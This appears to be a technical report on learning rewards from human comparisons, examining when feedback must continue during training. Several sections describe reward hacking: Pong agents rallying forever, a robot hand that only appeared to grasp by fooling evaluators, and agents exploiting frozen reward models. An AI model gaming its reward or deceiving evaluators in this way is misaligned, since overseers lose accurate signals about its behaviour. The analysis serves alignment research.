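How much a new answer changes the reward also depends on the 10% allowance for random answers, which has a cost that the paper doesn't mention. Let $P$ be the probability that the plain Bradley-Terry formula gives to the clip the person actually chose. Without the allowance, the answer pulls on the gap between the two totals with strength $1-P$. With the allowance the strength is

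$$\frac{0.9\,P(1-P)}{0.9\,P + 0.05}$$

If the model gave the chosen clip a probability of only 1%, the allowance for mistakes reduces the pull from 0.99 to 0.15. So when a reward model is confidently wrong about some new behaviour, training discounts the person's objection as a probable mistake, and it takes more objections to correct the model. That seems acceptable when corrections keep coming, though Christiano and colleagues didn't test the allowance separately.

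### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample from the database, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. The program holds back $1/e$ of the data (about 37%, also the average share that such sampling leaves out) to check each network for overfitting. It adjusts a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. It normalises the three outputs separately and averages them to get a single reward.

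The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips people compare. The program draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each network to predict the preferred clip in every pair, and sends people the pairs where the predictions vary most. For example, if three networks give the left clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, the variance is high and a person's answer should be informative. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the program leaves the pair out, even though every network is uncertain. The rationale is that the clips are then probably about equally good, so a person's answer would add little.

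Choosing pairs by the networks' disagreement had mixed results. The ablations, experiments that remove one part of the system at a time, included runs with random pairs and runs with both random pairs and a single network. On some tasks, random pairs did better. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a "crude approximation" to the method they wanted, which was to estimate how useful each answer would be. Three networks give little information about uncertainty. The pairs they disagree on may also be unusual, in which case the labelled clips come from the current policy but aren't a representative sample of its behaviour.

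Later experiments haven't settled whether choosing uncertain pairs works better than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues went back to picking clips at random because the ensemble brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs worked better than other selection methods in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that simulates teachers with various human failings. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested several selection rules, including variance across an ensemble, on comparisons of text summaries. None did significantly better than random choice, although the setup may have underestimated the benefit. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates, but random choice achieved most of the same return, and the length of the clips mattered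 more than how they were chosen.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, say that disagreement is still the most common rule of its kind for neural reward models, but object that it requires training several networks. They propose tracking the uncertainty of a single network within a small set of directions in which its weights can vary, then drawing as many versions of the reward model from this as the selection rule needs.

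Taking clips from the changing policy's recent play serves a different purpose from choosing carefully among those clips. The careful choice is an attempt to reduce the number of labels needed, and the 2017 method would work without it.

### What the raters did and what their time cost

Most of the human labels came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For Atari, their instructions were to play the game for five minutes, then choose the clip "in which better things happen". They were to judge only what they saw and ignore how the agent had got there. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent was good and letting it past one's own paddle was bad. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one in which its centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker when the two were close.

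People took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Comparisons were this quick because the clips were short. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, who had asked about whole runs, yet used less than ten times as much human time. They found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a moment to work out what was going on. Christiano's group chose roughly the shortest length at which viewing time, rather than that initial moment, determined how long an answer took.

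The reward model spares people from rating most of the agent's play. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps of Atari are about 926 hours of play, and someone rating every move would need nearly six months of full-time work for one run. The 5,500 pairs contain about five hours of play, or 0.55% of the total, in line with the paper's claim of less than 1%. Leike and colleagues give a lower figure of around 0.1% in their blog post.

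According to a footnote in the first version of the paper, a day on a rented machine cost about $25, and 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns, since the computing already cost nearly as much as the labels. The conference version leaves out both the footnote and the conclusion.

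The estimate covers only the time raters spend answering. Under the schedule above, the last 2,500 labels arrive over some 18 hours of training, and by the end a rater has about 45 seconds between questions. Unlike collecting comparisons beforehand, collecting them during training requires someone to be available all that time, or the labels come in bursts. The contractors, who signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, worked at an uneven pace, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this concentrated the labels too much in narrow parts of the game. They attribute the agent's irregular progress on the Hopper task to one contractor who departed from the schedule.

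Labelling is also inexpensive because the judgements are easy. Anyone can see whether a paddle missed a ball. If a fair judgement took an expert half an hour, 5,000 labels would take 2,500 hours, and labelling would cost far more relative to computing.

### How well it worked

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance. They compared training on human labels with training on a synthetic oracle's labels and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

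On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, reaching for a target and balancing a pole, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the synthetic labels contain no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to anything that usually precedes success. In the conference version, they add that the difference may come from subtle changes in reward scale or from the entropy bonus. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

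Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright. On two of the eight tasks, a researcher gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

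The seven Atari games were harder, and people gave 5,500 labels for each. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *Pong* and the shooting game *BeamRider*. They came near that level on *Seaquest* and *Qbert* but learned more slowly. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they improved a lot but never reached it. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels (around 3,300).

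Human labels gave unusual results in two games. In *Qbert*, a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge. The agent trained on synthetic labels did learn to beat it, so the learning algorithm and the reward model were both capable of it. In *Enduro*, the player has to overtake other cars, which an agent acting at random hardly ever manages, and the score gives it nothing to learn from until it succeeds. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the A2C agent that had the real score. It only did about as well as published results with a value-based method, so human feedback made up for a weakness of A2C in this game.

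Leike and colleagues are more negative about a couple of games like *Qbert* and *Breakout*, where they write in their post that the method "failed to work at all". The paper reports *Breakout* scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels, but those are for synthetic labels, and Leike and colleagues may have meant the results with human labels.

All of these comparisons between human and synthetic labels rest on very little data. Each human curve is a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Single runs can be very misleading in this field. When the programmer who rebuilt the system repeated a successful run on a toy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings worked only one time in three. It's safe to conclude that people can train such agents with a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, but the differences between human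 and synthetic labels on individual games are much less certain.

### Backflips and other tasks without a score

A method that only recovers a known score is of limited use, so Christiano and colleagues also used theirs, with the same settings, to teach three behaviours that had no reward function.

Hopper, a simulated robot whose usual task is to hop forwards, learned to backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour. By the end it could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. OpenAI puts its experience at about 70 hours of simulated time, while the clips in those comparisons, at 1.5 seconds each, add up to 45 minutes. The backflip shows the advantage of asking for comparisons during training. A robot that moves at random doesn't do backflips, so at the start a rater can only reward something like leaning backwards or leaving the ground. Raters can compare a clumsy flip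 with a clean one only once the policy has learned to flip.

The other two behaviours took similar effort. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In *Enduro*, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It did this for a substantial part of each episode but became less reliable when the background changed.

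For these tasks, the researchers gave all the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye. They knew how the algorithm worked and what it needed to see, so an hour of their feedback may be more useful than an hour of a contractor's. The backflip shows that people can teach a deep network something new by comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues used the tasks that have a score to test how much this depends on asking for comparisons throughout training.

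## The 2017 test of collecting all comparisons at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained agents with six altered versions of their system to learn which parts mattered. Two versions changed how the program chose pairs of clips. One removed the penalty on large weights, one cut the robots' clips to a single step, and one gave the reward model each clip's exact total reward instead of a choice between two clips. The last, labelled "no online queries", moved every comparison to the beginning of training. It is the paper's only experiment on when to ask for comparisons.

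### What they did and what they reported

A synthetic oracle answered all the questions in this test by comparing the true rewards of the two clips. It made no mistakes, and it reported a tie if the rewards were equal. In Pong the true reward is a point won or lost, so the answer depended only on whether the ball got past one of the paddles during each 1.7-second clip, and not on how well the agent played between points.

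On the robot tasks, each version of the system received 700 labels, and results are averaged over five runs. On Atari, the offline version received 5,000 labels and the others 5,500, and results are averaged over three runs. The difference of 500 labels is unlikely to matter, because on Pong, agents that received labels throughout training matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with only 3,300 labels, while some offline agents didn't learn to score even with 5,000.

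In a normal run, the first comparisons show a randomly initialised policy playing. All 5,000 offline comparisons probably showed this too. Christiano and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but their appendix calls this version "pretraining".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* calls the performance of offline training "poor" and describes one example. On Pong, offline training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and the resulting volleys could repeat the same sequence of events forever. The paper attributes the poor performance to a nonstationary occupancy distribution, meaning that the policy visits different situations as it learns. The reward model therefore "captures only part of the true reward", and an agent that maximises this part may behave bizarrely. The conference version keeps the Pong example but leaves out the explanation.

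Leike and colleagues attribute the same behaviour to the reward model overpredicting reward in situations where it had no feedback. They describe human feedback that ended early, although the 2017 test used the oracle. Missing part of the reward is a different error from assigning too much reward to something, and a numerical example shows how the two combine.

### How an agent could learn to rally forever

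Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of an untrained agent's clips show a lost point and 0.5% show a won point, and that the program draws 5,000 pairs at random. The share of pairs with at least one loss is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, or 1,800 pairs. The share with at least one win is $1 - 0.995^2 \approx 0.01$, or about 50 pairs.

In about ten of the 50 pairs with a won point, the other clip shows a lost point, so a model that has only learned to penalise losing already predicts the answer. That leaves about 40 pairs from which the model can learn to value scoring, each comparing a won point with a clip where nothing happened. About 1,590 pairs compare a lost point with a clip where nothing happened. A model that ignores the event in such a pair gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, giving a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Learning to recognise lost points can therefore reduce the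 average loss over the 5,000 pairs by up to 0.22, and learning to recognise won points can reduce it by up to 0.0055.

Each network also holds back about 37% of the answers, so it learns from only about 25 of those 40 pairs, and the penalty on large weights works against fitting rare cases. A network might still pick up scoring from 25 examples, since the ball always leaves the screen on the same side. Whether it does could well differ from run to run, which would fit the word "sometimes". (Choosing pairs by the networks' disagreement would bring in more won points if the networks happened to disagree about them.)

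Say the model ends up giving −1 for a lost point, as it should, but only +0.1 for a won point instead of +1. An agent that plays attacking shots and wins a share $p$ of the points then expects

$$0.1\,p - (1-p)$$

per point. This is positive only if it wins more than 91% of them, whereas under the true reward 50% would be enough. An agent that wins four points out of five would earn more of the learned reward by keeping the ball in play and never finishing a point.

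So far, however, an agent that won every point would still do best, because it would collect 0.1 each time. Now suppose the model also slightly overrates rallies, giving 0.01 for each step with the ball in play and nothing for the steps between points. Only the difference between the two kinds of step matters. The same bonus on every step would change nothing, because the Atari agents never saw an episode end and so couldn't prolong one.

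A bonus of this kind is plausible. The reproduction described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* trained Pong agents on synthetic comparisons. According to the notes published with its code, the predicted reward seemed to include a small bonus whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game itself gives none. In clips of poor play, a hit usually means that the agent has just avoided losing a point, so a network could easily learn to reward the hit itself. The bonus may even have helped the agent learn in this system, which kept collecting comparisons.

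The table covers 1,500 steps, or 100 seconds of play, for each of four policies. The untrained policy loses a point every 125 steps, with the ball in play for 110 of them. A clip lasts 25 steps, so this rate matches the 20% of clips that show a lost point. The table omits the untrained policy's rare wins. The two attacking policies finish a point every 75 steps, with the ball in play for 60.

| Policy | True score | Learned reward without the rally bonus | Learned reward with the rally bonus |
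|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, loses every point | −12 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Attacks, wins four points in five | +12 | −2.4 | 9.6 |
| Attacks, wins every point | +20 | 2 | 14 |
| Rallies without end | 0 | 0 | 15 |

With the bonus, endless rallying earns the most reward. Winning a point earns 0.1 but interrupts play for 15 steps, which loses 0.15 in bonuses. The real Atari agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, which lowers the loss to 0.14, so rallying still earns more. The learned reward still ranks all three trained policies far above the untrained one, and an agent that followed it would improve for a long time before anything looked wrong.

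The gap between the best policy and the one the agent chooses splits exactly into three parts. Write $J$ for a policy's total true reward, $\hat J$ for its total learned reward, $\pi^*$ for the policy that is truly best and $\hat\pi$ for the one that is best on the learned reward:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

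In the example this is $20 = 6 - 1 + 15$. The first bracket is how much the model undervalues perfect play, which corresponds to the missing part of the reward that Christiano and colleagues describe. Underestimates usually do little harm, but this one matters because the undervalued event is the purpose of the game. The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned reward by definition. The last bracket is how much the model overvalues rallying, which is the overprediction that Leike and colleagues describe.

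### When new comparisons would still help

Suppose the program collects more comparisons once the agent can return most balls and 5% of its clips show a won point. About 98 of 1,000 new pairs drawn at random would include a win, almost twice as many as in the 5,000 early pairs. The model would soon learn that scoring is worth more than 0.1.

Asking for comparisons later might not correct the reward. If an agent has settled into a rally that repeats exactly, none of its clips contain a point, so the oracle would call every comparison of its current play a tie. Those ties wouldn't remove the rally bonus, because two clips of the same rally contain the same number of rally steps and the model already rates them equally. New comparisons could correct the reward only if the agent still varied its play enough to score occasionally, or if the program compared some older clips with the new ones.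 This is a reason to spread the comparisons over the whole of training rather than save them for a check at the end, but it is inferred from an invented case. Christiano and colleagues did not try to correct an agent that had already begun to rally.

### How much early data can guarantee

A simple inequality relates the reward model's error on later play to its error on the data it learned from. Let $d_0(s)$ be the share of situation $s$ in the clips that the oracle or a person compared, and $d_\pi(s)$ its share in the play of a later policy $\pi$. Then

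$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)| \;\le\; \left(\max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_0(s)}\right) \sum_s d_0(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)|$$

The inequality follows from writing each $d_\pi(s)$ on the left as $d_0(s)$ times the ratio $d_\pi(s)/d_0(s)$, then replacing every ratio with the largest one. The average error under the new policy is therefore at most the average error on the training data times the largest ratio. That ratio measures coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations the policy visits.

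In the earlier example, the reward model is off by 2 in long rallies, which make up 1% of play at first and 60% later. The ratio of later to early frequency is 60, but the average error rose only about tenfold because the model also made errors in ordinary play. If the model were right about ordinary play, its average error would rise from 0.02, which looks excellent, to 1.2, the full 60-fold increase that the inequality allows. If a situation never occurs in the early clips but does later, the ratio is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing.

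Testing the model on held-back comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem if these also came from early play, because the test would measure how well the model predicts choices between early clips, which corresponds to the sum on the right of the inequality. Christiano and colleagues didn't publish a measurement of the sum on the left. In the three published reviews of the paper, one reviewer asks how closely the learned reward matches the true one, but none mentions the offline test. The explanation by occupancy distribution is therefore an inference from how the agents behaved, though a convincing one.

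The same difficulty arises with language models, where a situation is a prompt and a response. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points out that a finite dataset from one policy is unlikely to give accurate estimates for every prompt-response pair. A policy trained on those estimates may then do well according to the learned preferences but badly according to the real ones.

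Hu, Li and colleagues observe that most preference-based methods select the questions that should improve the reward model most overall. They found that this doesn't necessarily improve the agent, a problem they call "query-policy misalignment". One possible reason, based on the inequality, is that correcting the reward in situations the current policy rarely visits hardly changes the sum on the left.

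### Whether feedback has to continue in general

Christiano and colleagues conclude from the behaviour on Pong that "in general" people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, rather than supply a fixed set of answers beforehand. The clear failure on Pong is enough to show that nobody can rely on a fixed set of comparisons being sufficient, but the test is much too narrow to support the stronger reading of "in general", that fixed sets usually fail.

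The evidence comes from few runs. If "sometimes" refers to the three Pong runs behind the published average, one or two of them failed. One failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 91% (a 95% confidence interval). *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* repeats a warning that even five runs may be too few for a significant result. It also shows why researchers do so few runs, since one Pong run took about 10 hours on 16 processor cores, or 480 core-hours for three. An agent that never scores is a large enough effect to see without statistics, but these runs are too few to estimate how often to expect it.

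An oracle, not people, compared the clips in this test. A person might have given more useful answers about the early clips, for example by preferring a paddle that follows the ball over one that moves away from it, where the oracle would report a tie. The agent could then have learned sooner to return the ball. But the clips would not have contained any more won points, so it isn't clear that human labels would have prevented the rallies.

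I think the most serious limitation is that the test changed two things at once.

 

Christiano's group asked every question at the start, which also restricted the clips to the play of a nearly random policy. Offline comparisons can be more varied. Someone could save clips from an entire earlier training run, from beginner to expert, have the oracle compare 5,000 pairs of them in advance, and train a new agent on the resulting reward. If that agent learned to score, the cause of the original failure would be the lack of variety in the clips, not asking the questions early. The paper doesn't include this experiment. In practice, the learner itself is often the only source of varied clips, as it was for the backflips.

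Fixed comparisons can work where varied data exist. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes agents that learn both the reward and the policy from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. One agent learned to move in an orbit from a small number of comparisons between recorded clips, although a very different process had generated the recordings. It collected no new behaviour or comparisons. This contradicts the stronger reading of "in general", but the variety of the data wasn't the only difference from the conditions in Pong. An agent that learns its policy from recordings can't explore, and such methods usually discourage actions that the recordings don't contain. Both features help keep the coverage ratio low.

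Researchers are still working on this offline approach. *OPRIDE* (2026) fits a reward model to a set of comparisons, uses it to label a larger dataset that has no rewards, and then adjusts the discount factor to reduce the effect of errors in the learned reward. Such an adjustment could help in the invented Pong example. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step instead of 1%, the rally bonus it gives up by scoring is worth only 0.07, less than the 0.1 for the point. An agent sure of winning the point would then try to score, but one that wins only four points in five would still prefer to rally, because heavier discounting doesn't correct the undervalued points.

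The 2017 agents also had nothing to keep them near their starting behaviour. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist was puzzled that OpenAI later trained language models successfully on reward models that stayed fixed during each policy's training, despite the warning from 2017. A commenter replied that the earlier system lacked a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the starting model, and that this "seems sufficient to explain" the difference. The commenter added, more speculatively, that larger reward models on more realistic tasks probably generalise better.

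The first suggestion fits the inequality, since a policy that stays close to its starting point can't visit new situations much more often than before. But it doesn't fully explain the Pong failure, because the same approach would hardly have been usable there. A language model can already write before this training begins, whereas a Pong agent starts by moving its paddle at random and would never learn to return the ball if a penalty kept it close to that behaviour.

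Fresh labels don't always remove an exploit, either. Another commenter on the same post had trained a model to write tunes and deliberately let it drift, hoping to find tunes that fooled the reward model and label them to improve it. This "didn't seem to work", as the policy just found slight variations on them. This is one person's recollection of one project, but it counts against the claim in the 2017 paper's introduction that collecting feedback online "prevents" agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The paper's test supports the more modest claim that online collection avoided a failure that offline collection sometimes produced.

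The test also compared only two schedules, collecting all comparisons at the start and collecting them throughout training. The paper does not rule out that an agent whose reward model received new comparisons only two or three times during training could have done as well as one whose reward model received them steadily.

### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

In the Pong test, every answer was correct, and the reward model made errors on behaviour the answers didn't cover. In OpenAI's robot hand example, the evaluators' answers were themselves wrong. The hand was between the camera and an object, so it only seemed to grasp the object, and the evaluators preferred those clips. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick.

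Let $r_H$ be the reward that fits people's judgements of what they see on the screen. For any situation,

$$|\hat r - r| \;\le\; |\hat r - r_H| + |r_H - r|$$

New comparisons of the current policy's behaviour reduce the first term on the right, the model's error about people's judgements, but not the second, the people's own error. If a pretended grasp is worth 0 and the evaluators treat it as worth 1, further comparisons from the same camera will push the model towards 1, whether there are 100 or 10,000 of them. They may even reinforce the pretended grasp, because the evaluators approve of it each time the policy produces it. The Pong test couldn't have exposed this fault, because its oracle used the true reward directly, so $r_H$ and $r$ were identical.

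OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge how far the hand was from the object. A second camera would presumably have worked too.

A new comparison can distinguish the two faults if it shows the right pair of clips. In the invented Pong example, the model rates a clip of a won point about the same as a clip of a rally. The oracle would have contradicted the model by choosing the won point. In the gripper example, evaluators who compared a pretended grasp with a failed one would have agreed with the model.

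## 2018 to 2023, games and robots: freezing the reward model

The offline agents in the 2017 Pong test may have failed because nobody answered questions later in training, or because every clip showed a nearly random player. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, ran an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. They trained agents with regular new comparisons, then froze the finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch.

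### A reward model from a complete training run

The experiment covered nine Atari games, six of them from the 2017 paper. The other three, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, are very hard to explore. Agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress in the last two, since a rater has little basis for preferring one clip to another when the agent never finds anything. Most agents therefore started by imitating an expert's recorded games, so their first 500 comparisons were between clips of this imitation rather than of random play.

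An agent on the full schedule received 6,800 labels over 50 million steps, usually from a synthetic oracle. Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed during each round. By this report's definitions, this is batched collection with very short rounds, though Ibarz and colleagues call it online. The rounds were longer with human raters because they labelled new clips only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

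The freezing test used the reward model from the best run in each game, now held fixed, to train a new agent. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although its task should have been easier because it had a finished reward model from its first step, while the original had to learn from a reward that was still changing. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically during training while its game score collapsed.

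The original agents had done reasonably well in two of these three games. With comparisons throughout training, plus some extra ones generated from the expert's games, they scored about 52,000 in *Private Eye*, while a similar agent that learned from the real score reached 42,500. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they scored 3,000 to that agent's 4,640, and in *Hero* they scored 35,000 to its 106,000.

In 2017, the reward model had probably seen only an untrained policy's play. The frozen models of 2018 had seen clips from a whole training run, from first imitation to final policy, so a lack of later clips can't explain these failures. Varied data does seem to help, though. Ibarz and colleagues report a large drop in only three games, which implies that in the other six, Pong among them, the frozen models trained new agents about as well or not much worse. That makes it more likely that the Pong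 agents of 2017 failed because their clips were all alike. (The evidence is indirect, because the 2018 agents used a different learning algorithm and may have had the expert's games to start from.)

### Why a finished reward model still has loopholes

Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward and found that the two generally agreed closely across 1,000-step sequences but less closely across 25-step sequences. They concluded that agents can exploit a reward model that gives rewards at slightly the wrong time.

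In a hypothetical game, the agent gets one point for picking up a key. The reward model instead gives 0.25 for each of the last four steps before the agent reaches the key, and nothing for the pickup. A clip that shows the whole approach and the pickup still totals 1, so the model correctly predicts choices between such clips and uneventful ones. But an agent can step back and forth near the key without touching it. If it spends 12 of the 25 steps in a clip within the rewarded four-step range, it earns 3, and it can repeat this indefinitely. The model would give this clip a probability of 0.88 of beating one in which the agent takes the key. An oracle would always choose the clip with the pickup, so the first such comparison would strongly contradict the model, but a frozen model never receives that comparison.

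Even with continuing feedback, new comparisons may catch an exploit only after it has become common. If labels follow the stated schedule smoothly, each round of 100,000 steps brings about 50 new comparisons at the start of training but only about five by the end. Among the ten clips in those five comparisons, an exploit that takes up a fifth of the agent's time has an 89% chance of appearing at least once, while one that takes up 1% has about a 10% chance. This delay fits another observation by Ibarz and colleagues, that during ordinary training, scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

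The new agents also had much longer to exploit errors in the reward model. The original agents trained against each version of the model for 100,000 steps before the next update, while the new agents trained against a single version for 50 million steps, 500 times as long. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this longer training from the effect of starting afresh, so it doesn't show how long a reward model can safely stay fixed. Freezing the model for one million steps, then for five million, would have been a better test of that.

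Ibarz and colleagues write that they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and conclude that keeping a person in the loop prevents it in Atari games. Their own runs with human raters cast some doubt on this conclusion. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a rater penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. These agents received new labels throughout training, but the labels themselves were part of the problem, as in the gripper case.

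### From two experiments to a general recommendation

Late in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues) proposed learned rewards as a way to make agents do what their users intend, well beyond games. It cites both the Pong result and the frozen Atari models as evidence that agents learn to exploit a reward model that people have stopped correcting. Its remedy is "online feedback", which means training the reward model in parallel with the agent.

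They expect this to help with three of the five difficulties they list. It should reduce the amount of feedback needed, keep the feedback close to the situations the agent visits, and let the user spot attempts to exploit the reward. They add that the agent should ideally help decide when it needs feedback, because otherwise giving relevant answers in time could be too expensive.

Two experiments, which Leike and colleagues themselves call preliminary, are limited evidence for this recommendation. Both used simulated environments and mostly synthetic labels, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote all three papers. The two failures also differed, since only the frozen Atari models had been trained on clips from a full run. In both cases, no new comparison could correct the reward, and the recommendation addresses only that shared problem.

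Online feedback does not cover the other two difficulties. One is that some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as an assistant sending an email it should never send. Leike and colleagues call feedback on behaviour "only reactive" because it comes after the behaviour. To prevent such an outcome, the reward model must be accurate about things the agent has never done. They suggest asking people about hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, since a generated video of something the agent has never seen may be incomprehensible.

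They also claim that learning the reward separately from the policy lets researchers use a more capable agent in the same setup later. If the researchers also keep the old reward model, this is much the same as the freezing test. A reward model that works only for the agent it was trained with would not offer this advantage.

### A good agent with a faulty reward model

The freezing test takes up about half a page of the 2018 Atari paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made it a separate experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the first agent the sampler because its behaviour supplies the clips. Once the sampler has finished training, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a second, randomly initialised agent, the relearner. They then score both agents by the true reward.

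The main task was to make the two-legged robot Half-Cheetah run forwards. Each sampler received 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, in 50 rounds of 40. A synthetic labeller chose between clips at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so its errors followed the distribution assumed in the reward model. Between rounds, the sampler trained on the current reward. Only the total amount of this training varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount there were ten samplers with five relearners each, or 50 relearners in total.

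With more training, the samplers ran better but the relearners ran worse. Selecting reward models by the samplers' performance alone would therefore have picked the ones that were worst at training a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues looked for a possible reason in the comparisons. In a run with 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated among high true rewards, while those from a run with 1 million steps were better spread. As an invented example, suppose a sampler needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well. With a budget of 1 million, it trains for 20,000 steps per round and runs well after 40 rounds and 1,600 comparisons. With a budget of 8 million, it trains for 160,000 steps per round and runs well after five rounds and 200 comparisons. The other 1,800 comparisons are all between clips of good running. From them the reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running,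 but they don't cover the flailing on the ground with which a relearner starts.

The relearners' comparisons came mostly from the end of training and covered little of the behaviour the relearners started with. The offline Pong agents of 2017 had the reverse problem, because their comparisons came from the beginning of training and did not cover the behaviour they later reached. The coverage ratio is large in both cases. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because McKinney's group did not test whether rebalancing the comparisons would let the relearners recover.

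A second experiment, on a 20 by 20 grid, shows another cause of failure. A wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room, where the agent earns reward, from an outside room. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the outside cells rarely appeared in comparisons and the learned reward there was largely guesswork. With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five.

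The reason is that one large overestimate is enough to attract an agent. In an invented example, the best inside cell is worth 10, and a network's rewards for 200 unvisited cells scatter randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 will typically be about 11, and the relearner will go there. If five networks make independent errors, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to $4/\sqrt5 \approx 1.8$ and the typical maximum to about 5, so the relearner stays inside. The 2017 method averaged three networks, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used one. Some of their frozen models might have held up better with an ensemble, but nobody has reported testing this on their games.

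The evidence is still from small problems. Half-Cheetah's true reward is close to linear in the reward model's inputs. In another grid, of 10 by 10 cells, training the sampler for longer did not make relearning significantly worse, even though the measured distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause.

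McKinney and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on the cause. An agent's success during training shows that successive versions of its reward model guided it well from wherever it was at the time, not that the final version is correct, or even usable, for an agent that starts elsewhere. This matters little to someone who wants only the trained agent. But much of the evidence for online collection is that agents do well while comparisons keep coming. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a procedure is at most a way to learn a policy, with the changing reward as a useful aid.

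### Online comparisons that are not on-policy

Comparisons collected during training may show older policies instead of the current one. Many later systems keep a large store of old experience to learn more from each step, and they draw clips for comparison from the whole store. After 1,000 episodes, only 1% of clips drawn at random come from the last ten episodes.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues began by showing the problem on a small navigation task, where an agent must cross a square as quickly as possible. They ran the popular method PEBBLE with two common ways of choosing clips, at random or by disagreement between reward networks. Both mostly picked clips of places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips instead helped the agent learn much better from the feedback.

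The full method, QPA, draws clips at random from roughly the last ten episodes. It also takes half of the agent's training data from those episodes, and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones to enlarge the reward model's dataset. In experiments where a program supplied all the labels, QPA clearly outperformed PEBBLE and a stronger method with the same number of labels on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks. It also did well on three robot-arm tasks, where results varied more between runs.

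Because QPA changes three things, two other results are better evidence about fresh clips than its overall lead. Adding only the recent clips to PEBBLE improved the final results, although the larger gains also needed the change to the agent's training data. And when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of QPA's clips from the whole store, keeping everything else equal, including the number of labels, performance fell.

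The paper notes that the 2017 method did not have this problem, because its learning algorithms use recent experience anyway, but that these algorithms need far more steps of play.

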